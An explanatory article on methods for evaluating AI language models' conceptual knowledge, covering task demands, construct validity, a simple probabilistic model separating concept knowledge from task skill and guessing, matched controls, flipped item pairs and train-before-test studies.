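# Task-Dependent and Task-Agnostic Evaluation of What AI Models Know

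## Concepts, tasks and the scores that link them

Most evaluations of what an AI model knows or can do use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Most readers take a high score as a sign that the model has the knowledge the questions are meant to test. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that AI researchers mostly report results this way too, crediting a model that does well on mathematics problems with mathematical reasoning. But the score depends both on whether the model has the concept and on whether it can handle the particular question. Task-dependent evaluation uses success at such a task as evidence that the model knows the concept. Task-agnostic evaluation is meant to measure that knowledge while depending as little as possible on any one task.

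The difference matters in practice because people use the same scores to claim that a model understands something, lacks a dangerous ability, or is safe to rely on. If a model fails a test of a dangerous skill only because it cannot handle the answer format, the result is falsely reassuring. A model that passes a medical examination without having the medical knowledge may do harm in a clinic.

### What a language model computes

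A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These probabilities add up to one. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which number in the billions in large models, until the tokens that actually come next in human text receive high probability. To produce an answer, a program uses the probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

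A language model can answer questions using only next-token prediction. The textbook chapter *Transformers and Large Language Models* gives the example of a prompt that asks who wrote "The Origin of Species" and ends with "A:" to mark where the answer goes. Once "Charles" has been added, "Darwin" is the most probable next token, and the program selects it. The program could instead draw a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, and then the same model may answer differently on a second run.

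The probability of a longer answer follows from the probabilities of its tokens. If "Charles" has a probability of 0.6 and "Darwin" a probability of 0.9 after "Charles", the full name has 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Researchers usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. For an answer *a* with tokens a₁, a₂ and so on, after a question *x*:

log P(a | x) = Σⱼ log P(aⱼ | x, a₁ … aⱼ₋₁)

A model's written answer leaves out much of the information in its output. For example, a model that writes the wrong name may have given the right one almost as much probability.

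A model turns input into output through a series of computational steps called layers, each of which produces a vector (a long list of numbers) for every token. These vectors are the model's internal states, also called activations. A single number in a vector may not mean anything to a human reader, but the whole pattern can carry information about the text, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. Researchers need access to the model itself to study its internal states, and the companies that sell the most capable models seldom give outsiders that access.

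### From answers to a score

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, divide a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems. The metric is exact match, which is the share of answers that are identical to the ones on file.

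Exact match requires the model to write its answer in the form the marking program accepts. Scores can drop sharply if it does not, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns. Multiple-choice questions can also be scored without the model writing anything. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes the usual method, in which the evaluator computes the log-probability of each answer option given the question and treats the option with the highest value as the model's answer.

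This procedure leaves many decisions open. Evaluators may score the full answer texts or only the letters A to D, and the prompt may list all the alternatives or none. Every further token lowers an answer's total score, which puts long answers at a disadvantage, so many evaluators divide by length. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, show how much these decisions can affect the results. They tested six small Norwegian models, which differed only in their training texts, on the same benchmark under two setups. One setup scored each full answer text without showing the alternatives and counted correct choices. The other listed the alternatives with letters and recorded the probability of the correct letter. The setups also differed in how they rescaled and averaged the scores. At the end of training, the two rankings ran largely in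 opposite directions, with a rank correlation of −0.6 (−1 is an exact reversal), and the model ranked first under one setup was last under the other.

The models were identical in both rankings. They were two-billion-parameter models early in training, and other models may not show reversals this large. But Qian and colleagues also found that the best way to pose the questions depends on model size, so no single setup is neutral.

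### A child, a word and a question

Suppose a four-year-old knows the word "pet". She calls the neighbours' cat a pet but never the fox behind the shed, and she gets new animals right too. Her teacher gives her a sheet showing a cat, a hamster, a goldfish and a fox, and tells her to cross out the one that is not a pet. She misses the "not" and crosses out the cat. The teacher marks this wrong and may well conclude that she does not know what a pet is.

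The concept here is "pet". A concept is the reusable rule, category or relation that a test aims to measure. Other examples are "antonym" and "Nash equilibrium", a state of a game in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Crossing out pictures is the proxy task, the activity through which the teacher tests the concept. Task skill is the ability to carry out that activity, which the child would need just as much on a sheet about vegetables. The "not" is a task demand, a difficulty added by the proxy task that has nothing to do with pets. The test can also overestimate what a child knows. A classmate who has never heard the word "pet" might get full marks by crossing out the fox because it is the only animal with trees behind it.

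A task demand differs from difficulty. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, explain the difference with a test of arithmetic. Larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder, while putting the same sums in a story changes only the task demands. They admit that the notion is informal and that psychology has no precise definition of it. What counts as a demand also depends on what the tester wants to measure. If a teacher wanted to know whether the children understood "not", the word would be the concept and knowledge of pets would be the demand.

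The idea comes from developmental psychology, where it is often central to disputes about when children acquire an ability. A child may fail a test because she doesn't understand the question, has to keep several pieces of information in mind, or has to hold back a response that comes more readily. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the false-belief test as its running example. Maxi's chocolate moves from the blue cupboard to the green one while he is away, and the child has to work out where he thinks it is. A child who answers "green" may be unable to follow another person's beliefs, or the wording of the question may have confused her.

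Psychologists respond by making the task less demanding. Infants of six to nine months cannot name an object, but they will look towards it when an adult names it, which shows that they know the word. Hu and Frank applied this reasoning to language models and found that added task demands generally reduce the performance of smaller models more than that of larger ones.

### Performance and competence

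In linguistics, Noam Chomsky had already drawn the more general distinction between competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, and performance, the use of that knowledge on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, illustrates it with native English speakers who accidentally say "swimmed" or lose track of a sentence with too many nested clauses. They know the grammar but fail because of lapses in attention or limits on working memory. To an observer, their failures can look like those of an English speaker who cannot follow a conversation in Mandarin because they don't know the language.

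Psychologists added a way to tell whether a failure comes from a missing competence or from an obstacle to showing it. They remove the suspected obstacle and test again. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't understand gravity. Yet they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats in mid-air than at one in which it rests on a surface, which suggests that they drop toys because they can't control their hands well. The same method can also support the conclusion that a competence is missing. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the syntax, which strengthened the case that he lacked the competence.

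Firestone asked for the same treatment of machines, which he called species-fair comparison. His examples are mostly image classifiers. Some of these systems confidently label a pattern of visual noise "crossword puzzle", which is less bizarre given that they have to pick from a fixed list of labels. When he and a colleague put people under the same restriction, the people agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. But nine neural networks could hardly tell whether two shapes were the same or different, which people find trivial, and no constraint on the test seemed to explain this difference.

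When competence is defined as a kind of "knowledge", one can object that applying the definition to language models assumes a human mind. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, therefore define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under fair testing conditions. They complain that language model researchers reason in only one direction, from poor performance to missing competence. A model may also perform poorly because the test requires an immediate answer and the model needs to write out intermediate steps, much as a student needs pen and paper. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024) draws a comparison with a bilingual speaker who uses her first language until someone gives her a reason to switch.

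"Fair" can become an excuse, because anyone who wants to defend a model can attribute each failure to another demand. Millière and Rathkopf set two conditions. The demand must actually lower performance, and it must be conceptually independent of the ability in question. Researchers can check the first condition by experiment, as with the infants and the chimpanzee, but the second remains a matter of argument.

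High scores need the same scrutiny. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on a set of visual puzzles overstated the models' competence when the puzzles were presented as text and understated it when they were presented as images. Some evaluators now build the distinction between accuracy and competence into the score. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs questions about chains of "in front of" and "behind" relations and records whether a model answers both questions in a pair correctly. On the longest chains, of length 1,024, GPT-4.1 averaged 73.1% accuracy but answered both questions correctly in only 56.8% of pairs.

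### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. It is a property of the test, unlike competence, which is a property of the test taker. The term came from an American Psychological Association committee that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what to investigate before publishing a psychological test. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), who were both involved in that work, set out the idea at length in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They define a construct as a postulated attribute, such as anxiety or the ability to plan experiments, that the tester assumes is reflected in test performance.

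An employer who uses a block-sorting test to predict good workers doesn't need the notion of construct validity, because he can compare the scores with the work. The notion is needed when no outside measure is fully adequate. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an examination. The correlation needs no defence by itself, but a claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety does, because the test might measure academic ambition instead. The tester then has to show that the scores correlate with other signs of anxiety but not with, for example, vocational aims. Cronbach and Meehl also ask whether a test of "interpretation of data" measures reading ability, quantitative reasoning or only habits of responding, which could also be asked of a present-day benchmark.

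Researchers who wanted benchmarks to meet the standards of psychological measurement brought the idea to AI; Kearns cites a series of position papers arguing for this from 2021 onwards. Bean and colleagues later worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 benchmarks from leading conferences, and found that only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity. They also found that 21.1% of the benchmarks required a particular output format that can itself cause a model to make mistakes. They advise measuring only the target phenomenon, which in practice means testing the other skills separately and adjusting the score for them.

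### From task-dependent to task-agnostic

Task-dependent and task-agnostic evaluation are two ends of a scale. A single benchmark score sits at the first end. Nothing sits quite at the other, because even a researcher who never puts a question to the model has to choose which texts to feed it and what to look for in the result. Usage is accordingly loose: *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) applies "task-agnostic" to measures that it derives from internal states and from the probabilities a model outputs. The main methods, roughly in order of their distance from a single task, are these:

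- corrected benchmark scores, which keep the proxy task and adjust the result for skill at it;
- several tasks for one concept, so that no single task skill decides the outcome;
- stated rules, where the model writes down the rule behind its answer and researchers grade both;
- sentence probabilities, where researchers compare the probabilities of two sentences that differ only in the point at issue;
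- internal states, where researchers look for the concept in the model's vectors instead of its answers.

Parts of this order are open to dispute. Stating a rule is also a task, so a model that explains badly may gain little from being asked to state a rule instead of apply it. Evidence also does not automatically improve along the scale. van Duijn and colleagues distinguish between what a model does, what its internal states encode, and what it uses to compute an answer. A researcher may find a concept in the model's vectors that plays no part in anything the model writes.

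## Why one score cannot separate knowledge of a concept from skill at the task

Take a multiple-choice test of antonyms. To answer an item in the intended way, a model has to grasp the relation between the words and also cope with the format. Let k be the chance that it grasps the concept in an item, and t the chance that it carries out the task. If neither has any bearing on the other, the model manages both with probability kt. When it doesn't, it may still land on the right answer by guessing or through a shortcut, a feature of the items that yields right answers without the concept. Let g be the chance of that. The expected score is

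p = kt + (1 − kt)g

The score depends on k and t only through their product. Suppose each item has four options and a model picks one at random whenever it fails to grasp the concept or carry out the task, so that g = 0.25. Model A grasps the concept in 90% of the items (k = 0.9) but carries out the task in only 60% (t = 0.6). Model B grasps the concept in 60% and carries out the task in 90%. For both, kt is 0.54 and the score is 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.25 = 0.655. A longer test of the same kind would measure this score more precisely but would not distinguish the two models. A score of 0.655 is consistent with any k from 0.54 (if t = 1) to 1 (if t = 0.54).

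Multiplying k by t assumes that an item requires both abilities, which is often but not always true. *SkillEval* (2026), which uses benchmark results to estimate which skills each language model has, describes a puzzle about people trading books that requires following the order of events and tracking who holds what. Models with both skills solve it 74% of the time, while models with only one solve it 22–33% of the time. On another item, either of two skills is enough, so multiplying k by t would be wrong there. Models with only the skill of keeping to a word count reach 97% on that item, against 12% for models with neither skill.

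### Adding a matched control

A second test can break the tie between A and B. A matched control has the same format and demands as the main test but does not require the concept. For the antonym test, the evaluator might keep the instructions and the four options and ask which option repeats the given word. For the child who crossed out the cat, it might be a sheet of coloured squares with the instruction to cross out the one that is not red. Since the concept no longer matters, k drops out and the expected score is

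c = t + (1 − t)g

Model A scores 0.70 on the control and model B scores 0.925. To recover k, subtract g from both scores. This leaves p − g = kt(1 − g) and c − g = t(1 − g), and dividing one by the other gives

k = (p − g) / (c − g)

For A, this is 0.405 / 0.45 = 0.9, and for B, it is 0.405 / 0.675 = 0.6. The calculation assumes that k and t are independent, that t is the same in both tests, and that the evaluator knows g.

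Independence is doubtful because long, convoluted items can make both the concept and the task harder. Suppose k and t are both 0.6, but the model grasps the concept in exactly those items whose format it can handle. It manages both in 60% of the items, instead of the 36% expected under independence. It scores 0.70 on both the main test and the control, and the formula gives a k of 1. The division gives only how often the model grasps the concept in items where it manages the task. The two tests give no evidence about how often it grasps the concept in the other items, and assuming independence means assuming that the rate is the same there.

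The control may also be easier than the main test, since an item without the concept tends to be shorter and simpler. If model A managed the format in 80% of the control items instead of 60%, it would score 0.85 there, and its estimated k would fall from 0.9 to 0.675. The evaluator would then mistake failures of format for missing knowledge of the concept. The estimate is also unreliable for models with very little task skill, because c − g is then close to zero and small errors in the scores become large errors in k. An error of two percentage points in p moves the estimate of k by 0.27 when t is 0.1, but by only 0.03 for model B.

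The third assumption is the most likely to mislead. Suppose model C has a k of 0.3 and a t of 0.9, and a shortcut in the main test raises g to 0.5. Its score is 0.27 + 0.73 × 0.5 = 0.635, close to those of A and B. The control has no such shortcut, so C scores 0.925 there. An evaluator who assumes g is 0.25 because there are four options would infer a k of about 0.57, nearly twice the true value.

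| Model | True k | True t | True g in main test | Main score | Control score | k inferred with g = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.655 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.655 | 0.925 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.635 | 0.925 | 0.57 |

For questions about images, an evaluator can estimate g by leaving out the image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) compared accuracy with and without the image in ten domains. The image added 77.3 percentage points in one domain and only 1.2 in another, so no single value of g fits all ten. The estimate also depends on the prompt's wording. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 questions from three image benchmarks without the images. The model was less accurate when they told it that the image was missing and that it should guess than when they simply asked the question.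 When simply asked, models often describe an image that nobody supplied and answer from that description. An evaluator who measures g by asking for guesses may therefore underestimate it.

Educational testing has a similar problem. One of its standard statistical models, DINA (short for "deterministic input, noisy output 'and' gate"), assumes that test takers who have every skill an item requires answer it correctly, apart from occasional slips, and that everyone else guesses. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) applies DINA to language models. In *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, Gu and Xu (2017) proved which conditions a test must meet for the answers to determine all the unknown quantities in DINA. Each skill must be required by at least three items, including one that requires no other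 skill. After one single-skill item is set aside for each skill, no two skills may be required by exactly the same set of remaining items.

More data cannot make up for a badly designed test. Gu and Xu simulated 100,000 test takers on a test that broke the last of these conditions. Two sets of values fitted the answers equally well, with a guessing rate on the first item of 0.20 in one set and 0.32 in the other. For evaluators of AI models, the condition about single-skill items is the hard one to meet. A matched control comes close to requiring task skill alone, but nobody can write an item that requires the concept alone, because the model has to perform some task to show that it has the concept. Evaluators have to rely on assumptions such as independence in place of such items.

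### From failure to ignorance

When people have only one score, they tend to assume that the model is fully skilled at the task (t = 1) and read a failure as ignorance of the concept. Millière and Rathkopf call this auxiliary oversight, which means overlooking that something other than missing competence may have caused the failure. They trace it to experiments that give models less support than people, and to tasks with parts that are trivial for people but not for a model. Hu and Frank found that task demands reduce the performance of small models more than that of large ones, which suggests that this mistake is most likely with small models.

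Besides task demands, Millière and Rathkopf name two other causes. One is a limit on how much computation the model may do before it answers. They used an experimental model that can repeat its internal computation any number of times, and gave it a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in mason jars and "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". After a few repetitions, the model gave "jars" the higher probability. After more repetitions on the same sentence, the same model gave the higher probability to "glow sticks", the correct answer.

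The other cause, called mechanistic interference, lies inside the model. Researchers trained small neural networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, in which 9 + 5 is 2. A network could develop a general method for these sums and still do badly on new ones, because answers it had memorised earlier interfered. Its results improved later in training, once the memorised answers had faded.

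### When blaming the task becomes an excuse

The formula also shows how easy this defence can be to make. Whatever a model scores, its defenders can set k to 1 and attribute every failure to t. Even a chance-level score is consistent with perfect knowledge and no task skill. Millière and Rathkopf guard against this by requiring that a genuine demand cause a real drop in performance and be conceptually independent of the ability.

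Millière and Rathkopf recount a dispute about whether language models can reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that the models did at least as well as people on letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet. The models did worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting the positions of letters, which the models did badly unless they could run a computer program.

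This reply is more than an excuse because it can be tested. If it is right, the models should also fail a matched control that asks only for a letter's position in the shuffled alphabet, and their performance on the puzzles should recover when they can count by running code. If a model counted well but still failed the puzzles, the reply would not explain that model's failure. The requirement of independence is harder to meet, because Lewis and Mitchell could answer that finding the next letter in an unfamiliar order counts as part of a general ability to reason by analogy. No experiment can settle that, so evaluators should decide what belongs to the concept before they see the results.

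People can also misuse limited computation as an explanation for a model's failure, since they can always propose that the model needed more time. Researchers can test whether a model solves a problem with a stated number of reasoning tokens, but not whether it could solve the problem with an unspecified "enough" of them.

Mechanistic interference is the hardest case. Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that their reading is too charitable and that interference shows that the competence is fragile. They answer that researchers can isolate the part of the network that does the computation correctly, even when another part suppresses its output. That is a good answer for small networks that researchers have analyzed in detail. Outsiders cannot do the same with a large commercial model, where the only evidence of a suppressed competence may be the failure that the competence was proposed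 to explain.

A researcher can reasonably blame a model's failure on the task rather than on missing knowledge if they name the task demand responsible, test for it separately, and accept beforehand that some result would count against their claim that the model knows the concept. If they respond to each such result by naming a new demand, they are no longer making a testable claim about the model.

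### From success to understanding

The opposite mistake is to assume g is small and interpret success as understanding. In an extreme example, Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only language model on the public questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. The model had three billion parameters, which is small by current standards. On a held-out test set, it scored higher than all the leading image-reading models they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Because it could not see the X-rays, its k for reading them is zero, and its entire score is g, from whatever it learned about how such questions and answers go together.

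Evaluators can also dismiss a success too quickly. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a model lacks real competence whenever it reaches its answers differently from people. A model with a general method of addition that no human uses can still add. In an earlier version of their article, they contrast such a model with one that looks up sums in a table of memorised answers and fails when a sum is not in the table. Their argument is sound, and it helps define the terms of the formula. An unfamiliar method that works wherever the concept applies belongs under k, while a method that works only because of how the test-makers chose their items belongs under g. Evaluators can tell the two apart by testing the model on items for which the shortcut and the concept give different answers.

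Concept Hacking does this with images. In *Evaluating Multi-modal Language Models Through Concept Hacking* (2025), Li, Wang and colleagues tested 209 multimodal models, which take images as well as text, on 45 pairs of items covering nine basic abilities. Each pair has a standard item and a copy in which the researchers reversed the right answer by changing what matters to the concept, but left the irrelevant cues in place. One pair tests perceptual constancy, the understanding that an object's size doesn't change just because it looks different. The standard picture shows a bridge of even width that seems to narrow as it runs out to sea, and in the altered picture the bridge really does narrow.

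A model that understands perspective should correctly judge both the evenly wide bridge that appears to narrow and the bridge that really narrows. One that has only learned that bridges in such pictures are evenly wide will get just the first right. A model that treats everything that recedes as really shrinking will get only the second right. *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes the method in more detail and gives an example of the shortcut. Shown the bridge that really narrows, GPT-4o responded that converging lines "create an illusion of decreasing width".

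None of the 209 models came near human performance, and both kinds of failure occurred in models of all sizes. In the longer account, most models did better than chance on both versions, but unlike people, almost none did about equally well on both. GPT-4o was one of the models that did well on the standard items but worse than chance on the altered ones. This is strong evidence that a good score on the standard items alone can be a false success. The evidence is weaker for any single ability, because the 45 pairs cover nine abilities, an average of five each. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier.

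Flipped pairs have a mathematical advantage too. Suppose a question has two options, and a model that fails in the intended way picks the familiar answer with probability g in both versions. Its expected scores are

p₁ = kt + (1 − kt)g on the standard items

p₂ = kt + (1 − kt)(1 − g) on the flipped items

Adding these gives p₁ + p₂ = 1 + kt, so g cancels out. If k = 0.3, t = 0.9 and g = 0.9, the model scores 0.927 on the standard items, which looks excellent, and 0.343 on the flipped ones. Subtracting one from the sum of these scores gives 0.27, the true value of kt. But this is only the product of k and t, so the evaluator also needs a matched control to find k.

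This affects how to interpret a failure on a flipped item. Li and colleagues class models that fail the standard item as lacking the knowledge, yet they acknowledge that their questions also require language skills, counting and recognizing objects. Without a control for those skills, they are again inferring ignorance from failure. A model may even detect the altered detail and fail to report it. *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) tested three models on images that contradict common sense. Drawing eight answers per question instead of one raised the chance that at least one was right by 15 to 22 percentage points. The paper concludes that the models had access to the visual evidence but that their expectations suppressed it. However, eight tries would also produce more right answers by luck, so the increase is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seems.

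The kinds of error a model makes can help separate knowledge of a concept from skill at the task. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) paired ordinary images with copies that break a familiar expectation, such as the number of wings on a bird, and sorted the answers into right, wrong in the expected direction, and other. GPT-5 fell from 78.3% right on the ordinary images to 46.7% on the altered ones. On the altered images, 51.3% of its answers followed the expectation and 2.0% were unclear or off target. If the format had been the obstacle, we would expect more unclear or off-target answers. The prompts reminded the models of what is usually the case, which makes this a stress test, so the models might follow their expectations less often in ordinary use.

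A model can pass a test without understanding the concept even when the test items contain no shortcut. Some models define a concept correctly but then fail to apply it, which researchers call potemkin understanding.

### Comparisons between models and over time

When evaluators compare two models, these errors cancel out only if the models have the same t and the same g. Suppose g is 0.25 for both models. Model A, with a k of 0.8 and a t of 0.6, scores 0.61, while model B, with a k of 0.6 and a t of 0.9, scores 0.655. Model B ranks higher even though model A knows the concept better.

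Rankings of real models can also depend on g. Asadi and colleagues compared three models on image benchmarks, then removed every question that any of them had answered correctly without the image. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions, GPT-5.1 had led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 76.0% to 68.0%. On the remaining questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro led by 68.2% to 67.1%. The order of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks. This cleaning is crude. It removed 75.3% of the MMMU-Pro questions, but these have four options, so three models guessing independently at random would already have removed about 58%. It also keeps the questions that the models guessed wrong without the image, which can push g below chance. The new scores therefore do not measure k any more directly than the old ones, and Asadi and colleagues recommend them only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

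Comparisons between models and people are less reliable when the two groups get different help. In a case that Millière and Rathkopf describe, researchers found that people did better than language models at matching subjects and verbs across nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, but the models hadn't. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. The original study had compared people with high skill at the task to models with low skill at it.

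Both t and g tend to change over time. If k stays at 0.6 while training on the question format raises t from 0.6 to 0.9, the score rises from 0.52 to 0.655, and a chart of successive models will appear to show progress on the concept even though none of them knows it any better. One proposed remedy is to give every model the same practice before the test. Shortcuts can also raise scores without any gain in knowledge. Public benchmarks end up in developers' training text, and if g then rises from 0.25 to 0.5, model B's score rises from 0.655 to 0.77 with no change in k or t. Scores may also rise with model size because larger models handle the format better, even where they know the concept no better.

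## Correcting benchmark scores for skill at the task

An evaluator who suspects that task skill is distorting a benchmark can still use the benchmark. Researchers have tried giving all models the same practice, testing a model only on facts it already has, and splitting a score into the abilities that contribute to it.

### Giving every model the same practice

Developers often train their models on the kinds of task that benchmarks use. They may mix questions and answers into the training text, or pick the training text that leads to the best benchmark results. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this training on the test task. It differs from training on the test data, where a model sees the benchmark's own questions in advance. They don't consider it cheating, but it makes scores hard to compare.

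They tested 56 models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of world knowledge. They divided the models at November 2023, because developers' technical reports began to mention such practices around that time. Models that use more computation in training tend to score higher, so the researchers compared older and newer models at equal compute by fitting the equation

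A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is accuracy, C is the training compute and r is the score from random guessing. Models whose log C is below c do no better than guessing, and α sets how quickly accuracy rises with log C past that point. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. This lead was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

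The researchers then fine-tuned all the models, continuing their training on a smaller, specialised set of texts. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 examples of mathematical reasoning. The newer models' lead fell to half a percentage point on both benchmarks and was no longer statistically significant. Most of the change came from the older models, some of which rose from chance-level scores to well above chance.

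The researchers tested the correction on an advantage whose cause they knew. They fine-tuned copies of the older models and compared them with the originals. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models had led by. When both groups received further fine-tuning, the lead shrank to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

Another experiment changed the question format and required no extra training. ARC, a set of grade-school questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, normally use cloze evaluation, in which the evaluator scores each answer text without showing the alternatives. With this method, newer models led by only 0.1 points on ARC and 1.2 on HellaSwag. When the researchers listed the alternatives, as MMLU does, the leads grew to 12.0 and 11.4 points. When they switched MMLU to cloze evaluation, a lead of 6.8 points fell to 0.8. The questions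 were the same in both formats, so better knowledge of the subjects can't explain why the lead changed. This is strong evidence that newer models did better on MMLU mainly because they were better at multiple choice.

Before the correction, the Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than the Llama 2 and Pythia models, and the Pythia models did no better than chance. After it, all three families improved with compute in much the same way, and the gains since November 2023 in the best score for a given amount of compute shrank about sixfold.

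Abilities that researchers call emergent, because they seem to appear suddenly above a certain scale, also appeared at smaller scales when models had practice. The older models began to beat chance on MMLU at around 10²² training operations without practice, but at around 6 × 10²⁰ after 64,000 practice examples. The smaller models may already have had some of the knowledge but been unable to show it in the test's format.

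These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the gaps may be a different size in current ones. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found similar results in 36 instruction and chat models, so the problem is not limited to models without chat training.

### Whether practice also teaches the concept

Equal practice measures knowledge correctly only if it brings all models to the same task skill without changing how well they know the concept. Models A and B from the previous section tied at 0.655 because A knew the concept better and B was better at the task. If practice raises the task skill of both to 0.95, A scores 0.89 and B scores 0.68, which reflects the difference in their knowledge. But if B also learns the concept from the practice questions until it matches A, both score 0.89, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that they knew it equally well before the practice.

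For MMLU, the first case is more plausible, because the practice questions came from other benchmarks and the cloze results support it without any fine-tuning. The evidence is weaker for GSM8K. Hundreds of thousands of mathematical examples can teach a model to reason through word problems, which is the ability GSM8K is supposed to measure. Newer models may have trained on similar examples earlier. If so, their 19-point lead was partly a real lead in mathematics, and it disappeared because the older models caught up. Either a difference in task skill or a difference in mathematical ability would make the scores converge as they did.

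Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare their method to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers let everyone train at altitude rather than forbidding it. The comparison has the same ambiguity as the method. Altitude training presumably gave athletes more than familiarity with thin air, since they came to regard it as an excellent way to train.

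Practice can also teach shortcuts, especially if the practice questions come from the same source as the test. The text-only model that beat radiologists on chest X-ray questions had practised on such questions. If every model had done the same, they would have been equally prepared for the test, but their scores still would not have measured whether they could read an X-ray.

An evaluator can reduce these risks by choosing practice material that shares the test's format but not its subject. For an antonym test, the practice questions could be about geography. The HellaSwag results suggest that this approach is feasible. Fine-tuning on the general multiple-choice set, which was not assembled for HellaSwag, cut the newer models' lead on that benchmark from 11.4 points to 0.9.

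### Train-before-test and the agreement between rankings

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended equal practice to 24 benchmarks and 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's own training questions, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. They then examined how similar the model rankings were across benchmarks.

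They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Suppose one benchmark ranks four models W, X, Y, Z and another ranks them X, W, Y, Z. There are six pairs of models. The benchmarks agree on five and disagree on one, W and X, so

τ = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67

Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Across all pairs of benchmarks, the average tau rose from 0.52 without practice to 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks put an average of 76% of model pairs in the same order before practice and 88% after it.

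Tau rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks after practice. NQ-Open, in which models write short answers to factual questions, had been an outlier, but its average tau with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. Even the two mathematics benchmarks had often ranked models differently before practice, and their tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

To check whether fine-tuning had created this agreement, Zhang and colleagues measured the models' perplexity, or how well they predict ordinary text, before fine-tuning. They used Wikipedia articles, posts on question-and-answer sites and research papers from 2025, which the models could not have seen in training. For base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, the perplexity ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average tau of 0.78. So the later rankings reflect something already in the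 models. For instruction-tuned models the average was only 0.51, which the researchers attributed to instruction tuning making models worse at predicting ordinary text.

This does not show that the models already had the concepts in each benchmark, because a model that predicts text well may simply learn faster. Zhang and colleagues measure what they call "potential", the performance a model can reach after preparation. Potential is the right measure for a company choosing a model to adapt to its own needs. It is less useful for finding out whether a model in use today knows which drugs are dangerous in combination, because a model that could easily learn this may not know it yet.

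The method is also hard to apply in some cases, because many benchmarks no longer come with training questions and some companies make it difficult for outsiders to fine-tune their models. The researchers dropped six benchmarks because of anomalies in fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. The agreement they report therefore applies to benchmarks where fine-tuning works.

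### Whether one factor leaves anything to measure

The benchmarks agree so well after practice that they may all measure the same thing. Zhang and colleagues examined this by putting the scores in a table, with benchmarks as rows and models as columns, and applying principal component analysis. This method finds the pattern that accounts for the most variation in the table, then a second pattern in what remains, and so on. Without practice, the first component accounted for 70% of the variation and the second for 13%. With practice, the shares were 86% and 7%. For the Qwen models alone, the first component reached 93%.

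The researchers describe the table after practice as "essentially rank one", which means that multiplying one number for each model by one number for each benchmark would nearly reproduce it. Taken literally, this would leave nothing concept-specific to measure. A model's result on an antonym test would follow from its result in arithmetic, so there would be no need to test both.

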